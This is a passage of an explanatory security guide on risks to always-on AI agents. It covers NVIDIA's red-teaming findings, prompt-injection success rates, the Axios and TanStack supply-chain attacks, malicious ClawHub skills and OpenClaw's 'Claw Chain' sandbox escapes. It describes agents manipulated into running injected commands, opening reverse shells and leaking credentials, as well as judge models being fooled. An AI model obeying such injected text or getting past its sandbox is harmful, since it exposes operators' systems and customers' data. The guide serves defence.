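- **Tools that run arbitrary code.** NVIDIA considers this the most damaging risk in an agent that an attacker can reach. Many harnesses include a general command-line tool because it saves building a separate tool for each task. Removing it may not be enough, since an agent that can write files may be able to change one that another program later runs.
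- **No egress control.** The agent's environment could open connections to any address on the internet, so attackers could send data out or take direct control of the machine.
- **Secrets in plain text.** Keys and tokens were in files and settings that the agent could read.

NVIDIA did not report success rates, how many agents it tested, or how often the same failures occurred in agents that withstood the attacks. A team can use the findings to decide what to fix first, but not to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. NVIDIA develops OpenShell, one of the sandboxes it recommends, although it names Docker and virtual machines as alternatives.

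The testers manipulated the agent by posing as someone with a legitimate reason to ask, escalating gradually over many messages, or hiding a harmful effect inside a routine task such as installing a package.

### Why NVIDIA puts controls outside the model first

The most common defence the testers met was a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) that told the model to avoid dangerous behaviour. Some agents also had a second model to judge the first one's inputs or outputs. NVIDIA found that attackers could routinely get past both. The judge is also a language model, so the right text can mislead it in the same way.

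Agents that write software pose another problem for judges. These agents constantly install packages and run tests, so a judge that blocked these commands would make them useless. But installing a package can run any code its author put inside, so a judge may approve a normal install command that runs an attacker's code. A more intelligent judge would not necessarily help, because the command is normal and the harm comes from the package's contents.

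A firewall rule doesn't have this weakness. If it blocks all connections to unlisted addresses, it blocks them however convincing the attacker's message was. This works only if the agent can't change the rule, so NVIDIA recommends enforcing such limits in the surrounding environment, where the agent has no access to them. Its recommended controls, in rough order of importance, are:

1. Let only specific, authenticated people use the agent.
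2. Run commands only in a hardened sandbox that the agent can't reconfigure.
3. Block network egress by default and allow only the destinations that the task requires.
4. Keep secrets in a separate manager, away from the agent's files and environment.
5. Install packages only from vetted sources.
6. Give the agent only the tools that the job requires.
7. Limit the storage that the agent can write to.
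8. Use recent models, especially as judges.

Access control, the first item, gives the furniture shop little protection. The shop can restrict its staff chat channel, but it has to accept tickets from anybody. In the ForcedLeak attack, the hostile text reached the agent through a legitimate question from an authorised employee. NVIDIA's examples came mostly from agents that its testers could talk to directly, which may be partly why access control ranks so high. For an agent that reads messages from the public, limits on its network access and on the records it can read probably matter more.

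Controls outside the model can also fail. Salesforce's Content Security Policy failed because of one old entry for an expired domain. NVIDIA found that lists of permitted commands gave limited protection, since an attacker could misuse a command on the list. It still recommends such lists, but only together with an isolated environment and strong egress controls. The advantage of outside controls is that engineers can inspect them and correct the faults they find, as Salesforce could by recovering the domain, whereas no single edit can correct a model's susceptibility to persuasion.

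### What egress limits changed

When an agent had no egress limits, NVIDIA's testers could sometimes get it to open a reverse shell, a connection from the agent's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker enter commands directly. The attacker could then keep running commands on the machine even if the model refused every later request.

Where the limits were strict and properly enforced, the testers had to do everything through the agent. They had to keep it cooperative, get its answers past output filters and start new sessions when it began to refuse. NVIDIA says this slowed them down and made the attacks less reliable, but doesn't say by how much.

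Egress limits therefore make a model's own resistance more useful, because an attacker who might need to persuade the model only once on an open network has to do so repeatedly on a restricted one. Each request gives the model another chance to refuse and the monitoring team another chance to notice the attack.

The testers still obtained secrets despite the limits. The agents could read credentials in their own environment, and the testers often got them to reveal these in the chat. The firewall did not block these replies because a chat agent has to be able to answer its user. The shop's agent has the same open channel when it answers a ticket. If it can read the payment service's key, it could include the key in a reply to a customer, even with a strict list of allowed destinations.

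### Newer models are harder to fool

One can reasonably argue against putting so much effort into controls outside the model. They take time to maintain and sometimes block useful work, and models are improving. If a model almost never followed an injected instruction, a small company might sensibly accept the remaining risk.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its model GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). A direct injection comes from the person talking to the model, while an indirect one is in a web page, email or other material that the model reads during a task. Indirect injections succeeded 2.87% of the time, almost 300 times as often as direct ones. They are also the greater concern for an agent that handles tickets and logs.

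Anthropic's models have improved too. In June 2026, Digital Applied (2026) reported that attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. It cited Anthropic's system card, a document in which the developer describes its tests of a model. The attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker could adjust after a failure. Anthropic also said that Claude Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, achieved the best result to date on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. But in coding and computer-use tests, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview, so a newer model is not always the most resistant one.

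Attack success also depends heavily on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that looked only at the coding result would badly underestimate the risk for an agent that uses a web browser.

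The coding figures are also hard to compare across tests. Attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.6 in February and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 in June. The increase is more likely to come from stronger attacks in the later test than from the newer model being easier to fool.

### What a low rate means for a busy agent

Suppose the shop's agent reads 3,000 messages a month and one in 300 contains an injection. That makes 10 hostile messages a month, or 120 a year. The table uses the earlier formula for a filter that misses 5% of attacks and again treats the attempts as independent. It applies the formula to OpenAI's rate for indirect injection, Anthropic's rate for coding attacks and, for comparison, the much lower rate OpenAI reported for direct injection.

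| Success rate per hostile message | At least one success in a month | At least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.87% | 25% | 97% |
| 0.41% | 4% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

At the first rate, the shop should expect about three successful injections a year, even though the model resists more than 97% of attempts. The second rate is seven times lower but still leaves a substantial risk. At 0.01%, the risk over a year is small enough that a shop whose agent handles nothing sensitive might reasonably relax some of its other controls. Better models reduce the risk, but the available figures for indirect injection are still well above 0.01%.

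This calculation is greatly simplified. Many real attackers would be less skilled than those in these tests and would fail more often, while a determined attacker might do better by studying the shop and adjusting each attempt. The attempts are also not fully independent. If they had been in the test of Opus 4.6 using a computer screen, a 17.8% chance per attempt would have produced at least one success in 98% of cases after 20 attempts. The actual figure was 78.6% after 200, which suggests that attacks kept failing on some tasks however often the attacker tried. Repeating similar attacks on one task is therefore less effective than the formula implies. The formula fits better when the hostile messages come from different people using different methods.

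High scores may also reflect the age of a test. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests no longer reveal much. OpenAI responded by training GPT-Red, a model that looks for new weaknesses so that the company can fix them before wider release.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider and says its benchmark is the only one known to have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm sells security services, so it has an interest in finding such weaknesses. Even so, its results are a reason not to treat a near-perfect score on an older test as proof that a model is safe.

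The shop can lower a model's failure rate only by choosing another model, but it can control what a successful injection can reach. The ticket about the late sofa can't expose other customers' orders if the session that reads it can see only that customer's own order and connect only to the courier's real tracking service. If the session can instead read the whole customer database and open any website, a single successful injection could expose every customer's data.

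## Package updates that carry backdoors, from Axios to agent skills

An attacker who gets malicious code into a package that the agent installs doesn't have to manipulate the model, as the sender of a hostile ticket does, because the computer runs the code directly and the code may never appear in the model's input.

Suppose an engineer at the furniture shop asks the agent to write a script overnight that compares courier prices. The agent uses Axios, a free JavaScript library for sending web requests, and downloads it from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Axios becomes a dependency of the script, meaning third-party code that the script installs and runs. Axios has its own dependencies, which the package manager, the program that installs packages, also fetches, so the engineer now relies on code from several groups of strangers.

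### What happens during an install

A project usually specifies a range of versions for each package it uses, such as anything from 1.13.6 up to but not including 2.0. The package manager typically picks the newest version in the range, even if it came out a minute ago. It can record the versions it picked in a lock file, and later installs that follow the lock file fetch exactly those versions.

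Some packages include an install script, which npm runs automatically after the download. Honest authors use them to prepare a package for a particular kind of computer. The script runs with the permissions of whoever started the install. If the agent started it, the script can read any file and use any key that the agent can, even if the agent never uses the package.

A developer who installs the same package takes the same risk, and the install command doesn't show her what the script will do. But she mostly works during the day, when she might hear of an attack. An always-on agent may install packages overnight, when nobody is there to refuse the install. Every, the company that runs the agent Claudie, therefore advises, "Never let your agent be the first to install a new release."

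### Three hours of Axios

In March 2026, an attacker put a backdoor into Axios. *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes a post-mortem in which the lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, explained how it happened. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and convincing staff profiles. During a video meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, which was a remote access trojan, malware that lets an outsider control the machine. The trojan gave the attacker his npm login, even though he had two-factor authentication switched on.

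At 00:21 UTC on March 31, the attacker published Axios 1.14.1. Tafani-Dereeper (2026) found in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* that the new version's source code was identical to the previous version's. The only meaningful change was an added dependency, which Axios never used and whose name was close to that of a well-known encryption library. The dependency's install script downloaded a backdoor for Mac, Windows or Linux and then removed the traces. At about 01:00, the attacker published a second malicious version for people still on an older branch of Axios.

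The backdoor could collect details about the machine, list its files and run further commands, according to *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues at Google, 2026). The report attributes the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea, because the malware and some of the servers matched the group's earlier operations. The main branch of Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week.

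Bugs in the malware limited the damage. Tafani-Dereeper found that the Linux version crashed in containers and background services, where many always-on agents run, but only after sending the attacker a list of the user's folders. The Windows version never started its remote control. He reports no such bug in the Mac version, and Claudie runs on a Mac.

Outside researchers noticed the release at around 01:00. Socket's *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026) lists two warning signs: the added dependency was only minutes old, and it did not appear in the project's GitHub releases. People reported the problem on GitHub, but the attacker used Saayman's account to delete the reports. A second maintainer, DigitalBrainJS, could not lock out the stolen account because it had more permissions, and so contacted npm directly. Elastic Security Labs filed a security advisory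 with the project at 01:50.

According to the maintainers' timeline, npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first one appeared. Other accounts put the removal five to fifteen minutes later. If the shop's server is set to UTC, an agent that installed Axios at 03:10 would still have received the backdoor.

Trend Micro saw activity consistent with the attack in government, finance, healthcare and several other sectors. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says that an automated workflow for signing the company's Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version of Axios. OpenAI concluded that the attacker had probably not obtained the signing certificate, which proves that an app comes from OpenAI, but replaced it anyway.

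### TanStack, where the attacker needed no password

Six weeks later, an attacker compromised TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building websites, without stealing a maintainer's login. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attacker proposed a code change, and one of the project's automated checks ran the code before anyone reviewed it. The code left tampered files in a cache that the project's release system also used. About eight hours later, a maintainer approved an unrelated fix. The release system loaded the tampered files, and the attacker's code took the temporary pass that the system uses to publish on npm.

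Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on May 11, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. When someone installed one, the malware collected passwords and keys for cloud services, GitHub and other systems. It also looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with a copy of itself. Kurmi (2026), whose company StepSecurity detected the attack, reports that the malware spread to packages from the automation company UiPath and others.

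An outside researcher alerted the maintainers within about half an hour. TanStack had no alarm of its own. npm would not let the maintainers withdraw most of the packages because other software depended on them, so they had to ask npm to remove the files, and people could still install them for hours longer. TanStack also says it was lucky that the malware broke the project's tests, which made it easier to notice.

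InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that TanStack has since cleared its caches, changed the check that ran outsiders' code, and pinned its third-party build tools to specific versions. The monitoring company Grafana Labs was among the victims.

### Whether any agent was infected

Nobody has publicly named an always-on agent that installed either backdoor. This is only weak evidence that none did, since some owners keep no log of what their agents install.

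The Axios malware reached packages made for agents. Sonatype's *Axios Compromise on npm Introduces Hidden Malicious Package* identifies two npm packages with OpenClaw in their names that contained it. According to Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack*, one bundled a copy of the tampered Axios, while the other included the malicious dependency's code directly. Neither is the OpenClaw project's own package. GitLab's advisories for the two packages, *GMS-2026-67* (2026) and *GMS-2026-68* (2026), recommend removing the affected versions from any system that has them.

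Removing an infected package may not remove the malware. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the TanStack malware also wrote itself into a coding agent's settings and stayed there after the package was gone. The report comes from a personal site, but whether or not it is right, the shop should respond to an infection by rebuilding the agent's machine from a clean copy and replacing every key the agent could reach.

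### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Agents also have their own packages, called skills, which contain instructions and code that give an agent a new ability, such as booking travel. OpenClaw's skill marketplace, ClawHub, did not require a code review before publication. In early 2026, attackers uploaded many malicious skills to it in a campaign that researchers call ClawHavoc.

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 in its first audit, about 12%, and that later reporting raised the total to 1,184. The marketplace was growing quickly and had 48,682 skills by March, so the higher total doesn't mean that the share of malicious skills rose.

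A malicious skill can carry its attack in its instruction file instead of an install script. The model reads that file as guidance on how to use the skill. A virus scanner looks for harmful code, so it may miss an attack written in English.

### What carried over from ordinary packages, and what is new

Honest authors also publish unsafe skills. Li, Guo and colleagues scanned every skill on ClawHub for accidental flaws and checked 3,428 flagged cases by hand (*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, 2026).

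Like ordinary packages, agent skills can have outdated dependencies. Among the skills whose exact dependencies the researchers could determine, 49.6% used a dependency version with a publicly known flaw. An npm package usually becomes vulnerable after its release, when somebody finds a flaw in a dependency it already uses. By contrast, 78.3% of the affected skills had at least one flaw that was public before the author published the skill. Six months later, 55% of the affected skills had a new version, but skill authors had removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7% of cases.

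These figures make the danger look greater than it is. Input from the agent could reach the flaw in only 47 of the 1,555 affected skills. Mistakes in the skill developers' own code were rarer but easier to exploit. The researchers confirmed 315 skills that could run text from the agent as a command, and they successfully exploited 21 of the 22 such mistakes they tested in a sandbox. Broader counts, such as the Cisco finding cited by Wang and colleagues that 26% of about 31,000 skills had at least one vulnerability, call for caution because a team choosing skills needs to know how many of those vulnerabilities an attacker could use.

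The instruction file is a new source of risk. An estimated 910 skills had risky installation steps in their instruction files, such as downloading a script from a web address and running it immediately, compared with about 40 skills that had such steps in their installers. A scanner that checks only installers will miss most of these steps. The harness does not run the steps in instruction files automatically, but the model may follow them. Some skills also print credentials where the model can read them, though the researchers confirmed few cases.

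The researchers then gave an agent 200 of the flagged skills, along with content that contained hidden commands. The agent ran the attacker's command in 97 cases. In 95 of them, the agent had pasted the attacker's text into its own command line, which ran it before the skill started, so even a flawless skill would not have prevented the attack. When they repeated the 97 attacks, 92 worked again with the command line, but only 10 worked with a tool that passes text to the skill purely as data.

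The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, and a current one would probably refuse more of these attacks. But switching tools works without relying on the model's judgement or changing the skills.

### A seven-day wait

The simplest defence against a backdoored update is a minimum release age, a package manager setting that blocks any version newer than a chosen age. Every recommends seven days. The table shows how this setting would have worked if the shop's agent had needed Axios at ten past three.

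| Time (UTC) | Event | Agent with no wait | Agent with a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 00:21 | The attacker publishes Axios 1.14.1 | Can install it | Can't install it until April 7, 00:21 |
| About 01:00 | Researchers detect the backdoor | Can still install it | Still blocked |
| 03:10 | The agent installs Axios | Gets the backdoor | Gets a version at least a week old |
| 03:15 | npm removes the malicious version | Already infected | Unaffected |
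| April 7, 00:21 | The wait would end | Still infected unless somebody noticed | The malicious version no longer exists |

A one-day wait would have been enough here. The longer wait also protects against attacks that take more time to discover, but not against a backdoor that stays hidden for eight days.

Even if every customer waits to install new releases, security companies can still examine those releases for malware. These companies played a large part in catching both attacks.

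OpenAI's experience supports the rule. It blamed the Axios incident partly on the lack of a minimum release age and began introducing one. Two employees' computers did not yet have the new settings when the TanStack attack happened, and the malware stole some credentials from code repositories those employees could access. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the settings would have prevented the download.

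The wait is risky when the new release is an urgent security fix. If the maintainers of a library publish a fix at noon on Monday for a flaw that criminals are already using, a seven-day wait keeps the shop's agent on the vulnerable version until noon the following Monday. In that time, other attackers can also compare the two versions to learn where the flaw is.

pnpm (2025), a package manager for JavaScript, handles this with a list of exceptions, on which a team can name one exact version that may skip the wait. If an engineer reads the announcement and adds the fix at four on Monday afternoon, the delay falls from 168 hours to four. The agent must not be able to edit this list. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a malicious version, describe it as an urgent fix, and send a ticket that persuades the agent to make an exception.

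### Pins, provenance and approved sources

A team can also pin a dependency, which means allowing only one exact version. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says that lock files pinning Axios protected companies, as did policies that stopped install scripts from running automatically. A pin has to identify the code itself, with a fingerprint of its exact contents. OpenAI's signing workflow instead referred to one of its build tools by a label, which the tool's owner can point at new code.

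Pins also keep old flaws in place. Most of the vulnerable exact pins in ClawHub's Python skills came from five authors who had copied long lists of whatever was installed on their systems. Researchers disagree about whether pinning is better overall, since flexible ranges leave fewer outdated dependencies. For an always-on agent, pinning seems safer, provided someone at the company regularly reviews the pins and updates them after the waiting period.

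Provenance is a signed record of the build system and source code that produced a package. Checking for it would have stopped the Axios attack. The project's automated release system published the genuine version 1.14.0 with this record, while the attacker uploaded 1.14.1 directly from Saayman's account without one.

The same check would have passed the TanStack packages, because the attacker published them through the project's real release system. StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, explains that provenance confirms which system built a package but not whether that system was working as intended. SLSA (2026), the project behind the standard for provenance records, replies that the signatures were valid but the build system lacked the isolation that the claimed security level requires. An ordinary customer has little chance of checking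 that isolation, so a valid record is better treated as a minimum requirement than as proof of safety.

Larsen and colleagues recommend that companies run their own package repository that serves only versions known to be good. The shop could apply the waiting period, the pins and the provenance check in this one place, and the firewall could block the agent from reaching npm directly. But an agent that needs a new library at night would have to wait for an engineer to approve it in the morning.

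The shop also has to block installs from arbitrary web addresses, or the agent could bypass the repository. Each malicious TanStack package listed an extra dependency that pointed to GitHub instead of npm, and many of the risky steps in ClawHub's skills involve downloading from a web address. A file hosted there may have no reliable release date for the waiting rule to check, and its owner can replace it at any time. A list of allowed destinations helps, but an agent that opens code changes probably needs GitHub on that list, so the shop must also configure the package manager to install only from its repository. If the agent's job never requires new software, the shop can remove the package manager from its environment.

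## Claw Chain, four flaws in and around OpenClaw's sandbox

If the backdoored version of Axios had reached the furniture shop's agent on an unprotected server, its install script could have accessed everything the agent can. A sandbox would have limited the script to what was inside the sandbox, as long as the script couldn't escape.

### What a container separates and what it shares

Most agent sandboxes are containers. A container is a group of ordinary programs that the operating system gives a private view of the machine. They see their own files, running programs and network connections, but not those of the host, the computer they run on. They still share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, disks and other hardware. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it isolates programs more strongly but needs more memory and starts more slowly.

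A flaw in the shared kernel can let a program out of its container. None of the escapes described below needed one. They went through openings that exist on purpose, because an agent with no way to reach anything outside would be useless. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, a page of the project's documentation, covers the usual ones:

- **Mounted folders.** A mount makes a folder on the host appear inside the container. The shop's agent may need one to edit the shop's code, and the container gives that folder no protection beyond an optional read-only setting.
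- **Network settings.** OpenClaw's Docker containers have no network by default, but an agent that compares courier prices needs one. Installing extra software while a container is being set up takes a network connection, a writable system and administrator rights inside the container. An engineer in a hurry may allow all three, although she could build the software into the container's image beforehand.
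- **The gateway.** It stays on the host and decides what each container may mount and reach. Anyone who controls the gateway can therefore loosen the sandbox from outside.

By default, OpenClaw also gives each agent one container for all its sandboxed sessions, so a file planted through a hostile ticket in one session may still be there in the next. The documentation calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary" and describes it as useful for when the model "does something dumb", which is easier to contain than an attack.

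### Earlier escapes, and a way to switch the sandbox off

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 advisories, 39 of which concern the container boundary, including 2 critical and 14 high-severity ones. In the case they examine most closely, OpenClaw passed container settings to Docker, the program that creates the containers, without checking them. The code treated the settings as coming from the operator, but a malicious plugin or an agent session with write access to the configuration could also supply them.

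An attacker could use such settings to put the container on the host's network or turn off Linux's security profiles. The most dangerous option was to mount the socket through which Docker receives commands. Code inside the container could then use the socket to start another container with full access to the host.

The fix added 691 lines and removed six. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw had relied entirely on Docker's defaults for isolation and enforced none itself. According to its documentation, OpenClaw now refuses to mount the socket, system folders and the home-directory folders that usually hold cloud and login keys.

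CVE-2026-25253, disclosed at the start of February 2026, let an attacker bypass the container by taking over the gateway. An owner manages OpenClaw through a control page in the browser. The page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, automatically connected to that address and sent it the owner's stored access token. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that one click on a crafted link could give an attacker the token. The attacker could then use it to connect to the real gateway, change its sandbox and tool policies, and run commands.

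Some owners had set the gateway to accept connections only from its own machine, but this didn't protect them because their browser was running on that machine. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.8 and dates the fix, version 2026.1.29, to January 30. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) reported no confirmed widespread exploitation as of February 4. A stronger container wouldn't have helped, since the attacker could turn sandboxing off.

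### What Cyera found

The security company Cyera reported four more flaws on April 22 to OpenClaw's maintainers, who released fixes the next day in version 2026.4.22, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Claw Chain’ OpenClaw Flaws Allow Sandbox Escape, Backdoor Delivery*. Cyera published its findings on May 15 under the name Claw Chain.

To use the chain, an attacker must already have code running inside the sandbox. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) lists a malicious plugin, a prompt injection and other compromised input as ways to get it there.

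| Flaw | What it let an attacker do | Cyera's score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44112 | Write files outside the folder assigned to the sandbox | 9.6 |
| CVE-2026-44113 | Read files outside that folder | 7.7 |
| CVE-2026-44115 | Obtain keys and tokens through a command that looked harmless | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-44118 | Pose as the owner and change the gateway's configuration and scheduled jobs | 7.8 |

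Cyera says an attacker could use three of the flaws in parallel from the same starting point, so despite the name "chain", fixing any one flaw would not necessarily stop the attack. If the shop had fixed only the flaw that allowed the false claim of ownership, the attacker could still have read its files.

### The gap between checking a path and using it

Suppose the agent asks OpenClaw to save a courier report in its work folder. OpenClaw checks that the path leads inside the folder, then writes the file. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces part of the path with a symbolic link, a shortcut to another location, so OpenClaw writes the file somewhere else on the host. The path was valid when OpenClaw checked it, but its destination changed before the write.

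Programmers call this a time-of-check/time-of-use race. CVE-2026-44112 was one in writing files, and CVE-2026-44113 was one in reading them. OpenClaw also checked permissions only at the start of a long job, which is the same flaw with a longer gap between check and use.

The fix is to check the file itself rather than its path. For reads, according to the maintainers' description reproduced in Kodem Security's *CVE-2026-44113* (2026), OpenClaw now opens the file first, without following links where the operating system allows this, and verifies the opened file before returning any of its contents. Changing the path later no longer matters because OpenClaw already has the file open. For writes, according to the advisory in Corgea's *OpenClaw*, OpenClaw now works out the true destination, rejects unsafe links and uses a write function confined to the permitted folder.

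OpenClaw had fixed a similar race condition only weeks before. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41296* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a race in the code that reads files from remote sandboxes, which was fixed in version 2026.3.31. The maintainers evidently did not find every other instance of the mistake when they fixed that one.

### Believing a caller who claims to be the owner

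CVE-2026-44118 concerned the loopback connection, through which programs on the same machine reach OpenClaw's tools. OpenClaw reserves some operations for the owner, but to identify the owner it relied on a label in each request that the sender could set. Any local program with a valid access token could therefore pose as the owner and use those operations.

The agent Ash made a similar mistake when it accepted the display name "Chris" as proof of identity. OpenClaw's mistake was in ordinary code, so a more sceptical model would not have prevented it. Corgea reports that, after the fix, OpenClaw issues different tokens to owners and non-owners and uses only the token to identify the caller. In July, GitLab's *CVE-2026-53818* (2026) described another flaw on the same connection, which let non-owners skip the owner-only rules.

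CVE-2026-44115 was a flaw in OpenClaw's list of approved commands. The shell, the program that runs typed commands, first replaces certain placeholders with stored values, which can include secret keys. OpenClaw inspected the command before this replacement and missed placeholders inside a block of text attached to it. The approved command could therefore "look safer than what the shell would evaluate", according to GCVE's *GHSA-X3H8-JRGH-P8JX* (2026). OpenClaw now inspects these blocks and rejects any in which the shell would replace placeholders.

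Suwansathit and colleagues had traced three earlier ways around the list to the same assumption, that software can tell what a command will do by reading its text. They recommend a checker that interprets a command as the shell would and refuses anything it can't interpret. That is hard to do, and until OpenClaw does it, the shop should expect more flaws of this type.

### OpenClaw's connector or NVIDIA's OpenShell

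The two file flaws were in OpenClaw's connector to OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software. The advisories for them mention OpenShell, so some reports described a race "in the OpenShell sandbox", which wrongly suggests that NVIDIA's product failed.

OpenClaw's *OpenShell*, the documentation page for the connector, shows how a file could end up in the wrong place without any failure in OpenShell. In the default "mirror" mode, the main copy of the agent's work folder stays on the host, and OpenClaw copies it into the sandbox before each command and copies the changes back afterwards. When the agent edits a file with OpenClaw's file tools, the connector also handles the copy on the host. OpenClaw itself therefore made the unsafe write, outside the boundaries that OpenShell enforces.

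The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026), lists OpenClaw as the only affected product, and SentinelOne confirms in its advice on the flaw that the fix was a change to OpenClaw's code. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38245* (2026) lists OpenShell among the affected products, but its description mentions only OpenClaw versions and its only remedy is to update OpenClaw.

Who was exposed depended on where each flaw was. OpenClaw uses Docker by default when an owner turns on sandboxing, so the two file flaws affected only installations that had switched to the OpenShell connector. Installations without a sandbox had no barrier to bypass, but that did not make them safer. The other two flaws were in OpenClaw's general code and did not depend on OpenShell.

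The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* says that installations hardened with NVIDIA's NemoClaw would also have been affected. The claim is based on where the flaws are inside OpenClaw, and the article cites no test. It would apply only to installations that used the vulnerable connector.

### Why one flaw has two scores

Many reports rated CVE-2026-44112 as critical, with a severity score of 9.6, while others rated it as medium, at 6.3. Both scores come from version 3.1 of CVSS, which uses answers to a set of questions about a flaw to calculate a score from 0 to 10. Two organisations answered the questions differently, and one of them revised its answers.

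VulnCheck, the security company that issued the CVE number, published the first score. NIST, the US standards agency, then scored the flaw itself for the National Vulnerability Database. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) lists both early scores, and the MITRE record has VulnCheck's revised score.

| Date in May 2026 | Scored by | Difficulty of the attack | Harm beyond the flawed component | Can stop a service | Score |
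|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | VulnCheck | High | No | No | 5.3 |
| 7 | NIST | High | Yes | No | 6.3 |
| 13 | VulnCheck, revised | Low | Yes | Yes | 9.6 |

All three assessments agree that an attacker needs only low privileges and could do serious damage to files. NIST's score and VulnCheck's revised score differ on how difficult the attack is and whether the attacker could stop a service. Under the CVSS formula, changing only the difficulty from high to low raises the score from 6.3 to 7.7, and adding the ability to stop a service raises it to 9.6. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) gives scores of 7.7 and 6.3 for the read flaw, the same difference that changing the difficulty alone produces.

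NIST has the better case on difficulty, at least by the definitions. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) explains the "low" answer as "no weird race conditions or rare setup", and this flaw is a race condition. In practice the attack may be easier than that sounds, since someone with code in the sandbox could keep trying until the timing worked. Cyera adds that the agent's automatic writing makes the flaw worse. VulnCheck's revised answer on stopping a service seems right, because an attacker who can overwrite files on the host can probably break the programs that depend on them.

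The maintainers' advisory still gives the flaw a medium rating of 5.3. They accepted the flaw and fixed it within a day, which is a reason not to dismiss the 9.6 score as another of the exaggerated reports Steinberger complained about. For the shop, whether its agent used the OpenShell connector matters more than the score. If it did, the update was urgent under either rating.

### Exposed servers are not victims

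Cyera reported about 65,000 publicly reachable OpenClaw servers according to Shodan and about 180,000 according to ZoomEye, two search engines that scan the internet for connected machines. A CybersecurityNews headline, linked from the tracking page *CVE-2026-44112* (2026), put the number of exposed servers at 245,000, the sum of the two counts. That total must count many servers twice, because both services scan the same internet.

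Neither count shows how many servers ran a vulnerable version, used the OpenShell connector or had an attacker's code inside. The counts also omit some machines that were at risk. The shop's server could be invisible to both search engines and still receive a hostile ticket or install a malicious plugin.

There is little evidence of actual attacks. On May 7, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the write flaw, but this was eight days before Cyera's announcement made the flaw widely known. The tracking page counts five public exploits on GitHub, but of the three with a description, two are news digests and one is a list of OpenClaw's flaws.

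### Patches, mounts, virtual machines and locked settings

Updating to version 2026.4.22 is the only remedy that closes all four holes. The seven-day wait would have delayed the update until April 30, before the maintainers published their advisories on May 4. But the repaired code was public from April 23, so an engineer who knew what the release contained would have had good reason to skip the wait. The update doesn't invalidate stolen keys, so Cyera also advises owners to replace every credential that OpenClaw could reach.

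Mounting fewer folders helps against flaws that nobody has found yet. If the agent only compares courier prices, the shop can leave OpenClaw's default in place, which keeps the agent's main work folder out of the sandbox. If the agent edits code, the shop can give it a copy of only the project it is working on. OpenClaw's documentation says that folders containing secrets should be read-only unless writing is absolutely required. That prevents tampering, but an agent that can read a key can also leak it, so it is safer not to mount those folders at all.

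In mirror mode, the OpenShell connector now also excludes symbolic links and the history and settings of Git repositories when it copies files between the sandbox and the host, so code from the sandbox can't get into scripts that the host trusts. As a result, a repository created inside the sandbox loses its history before the next command. An agent that proposes code changes would therefore need "remote" mode, in which the main copy is in the sandbox and OpenClaw doesn't copy changes back to the host.

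A virtual machine provides stronger isolation than a container, but its benefit depends on what the shop runs inside it. If only the agent's commands run there while OpenClaw handles their files from the host, a faulty connector can still make the same unsafe write. If the whole installation runs there, including the gateway, an attacker who escapes the inner sandbox is still inside the virtual machine. This makes the shop's other systems much safer, but doesn't protect any keys stored in the virtual machine. The shop must also update another operating system.

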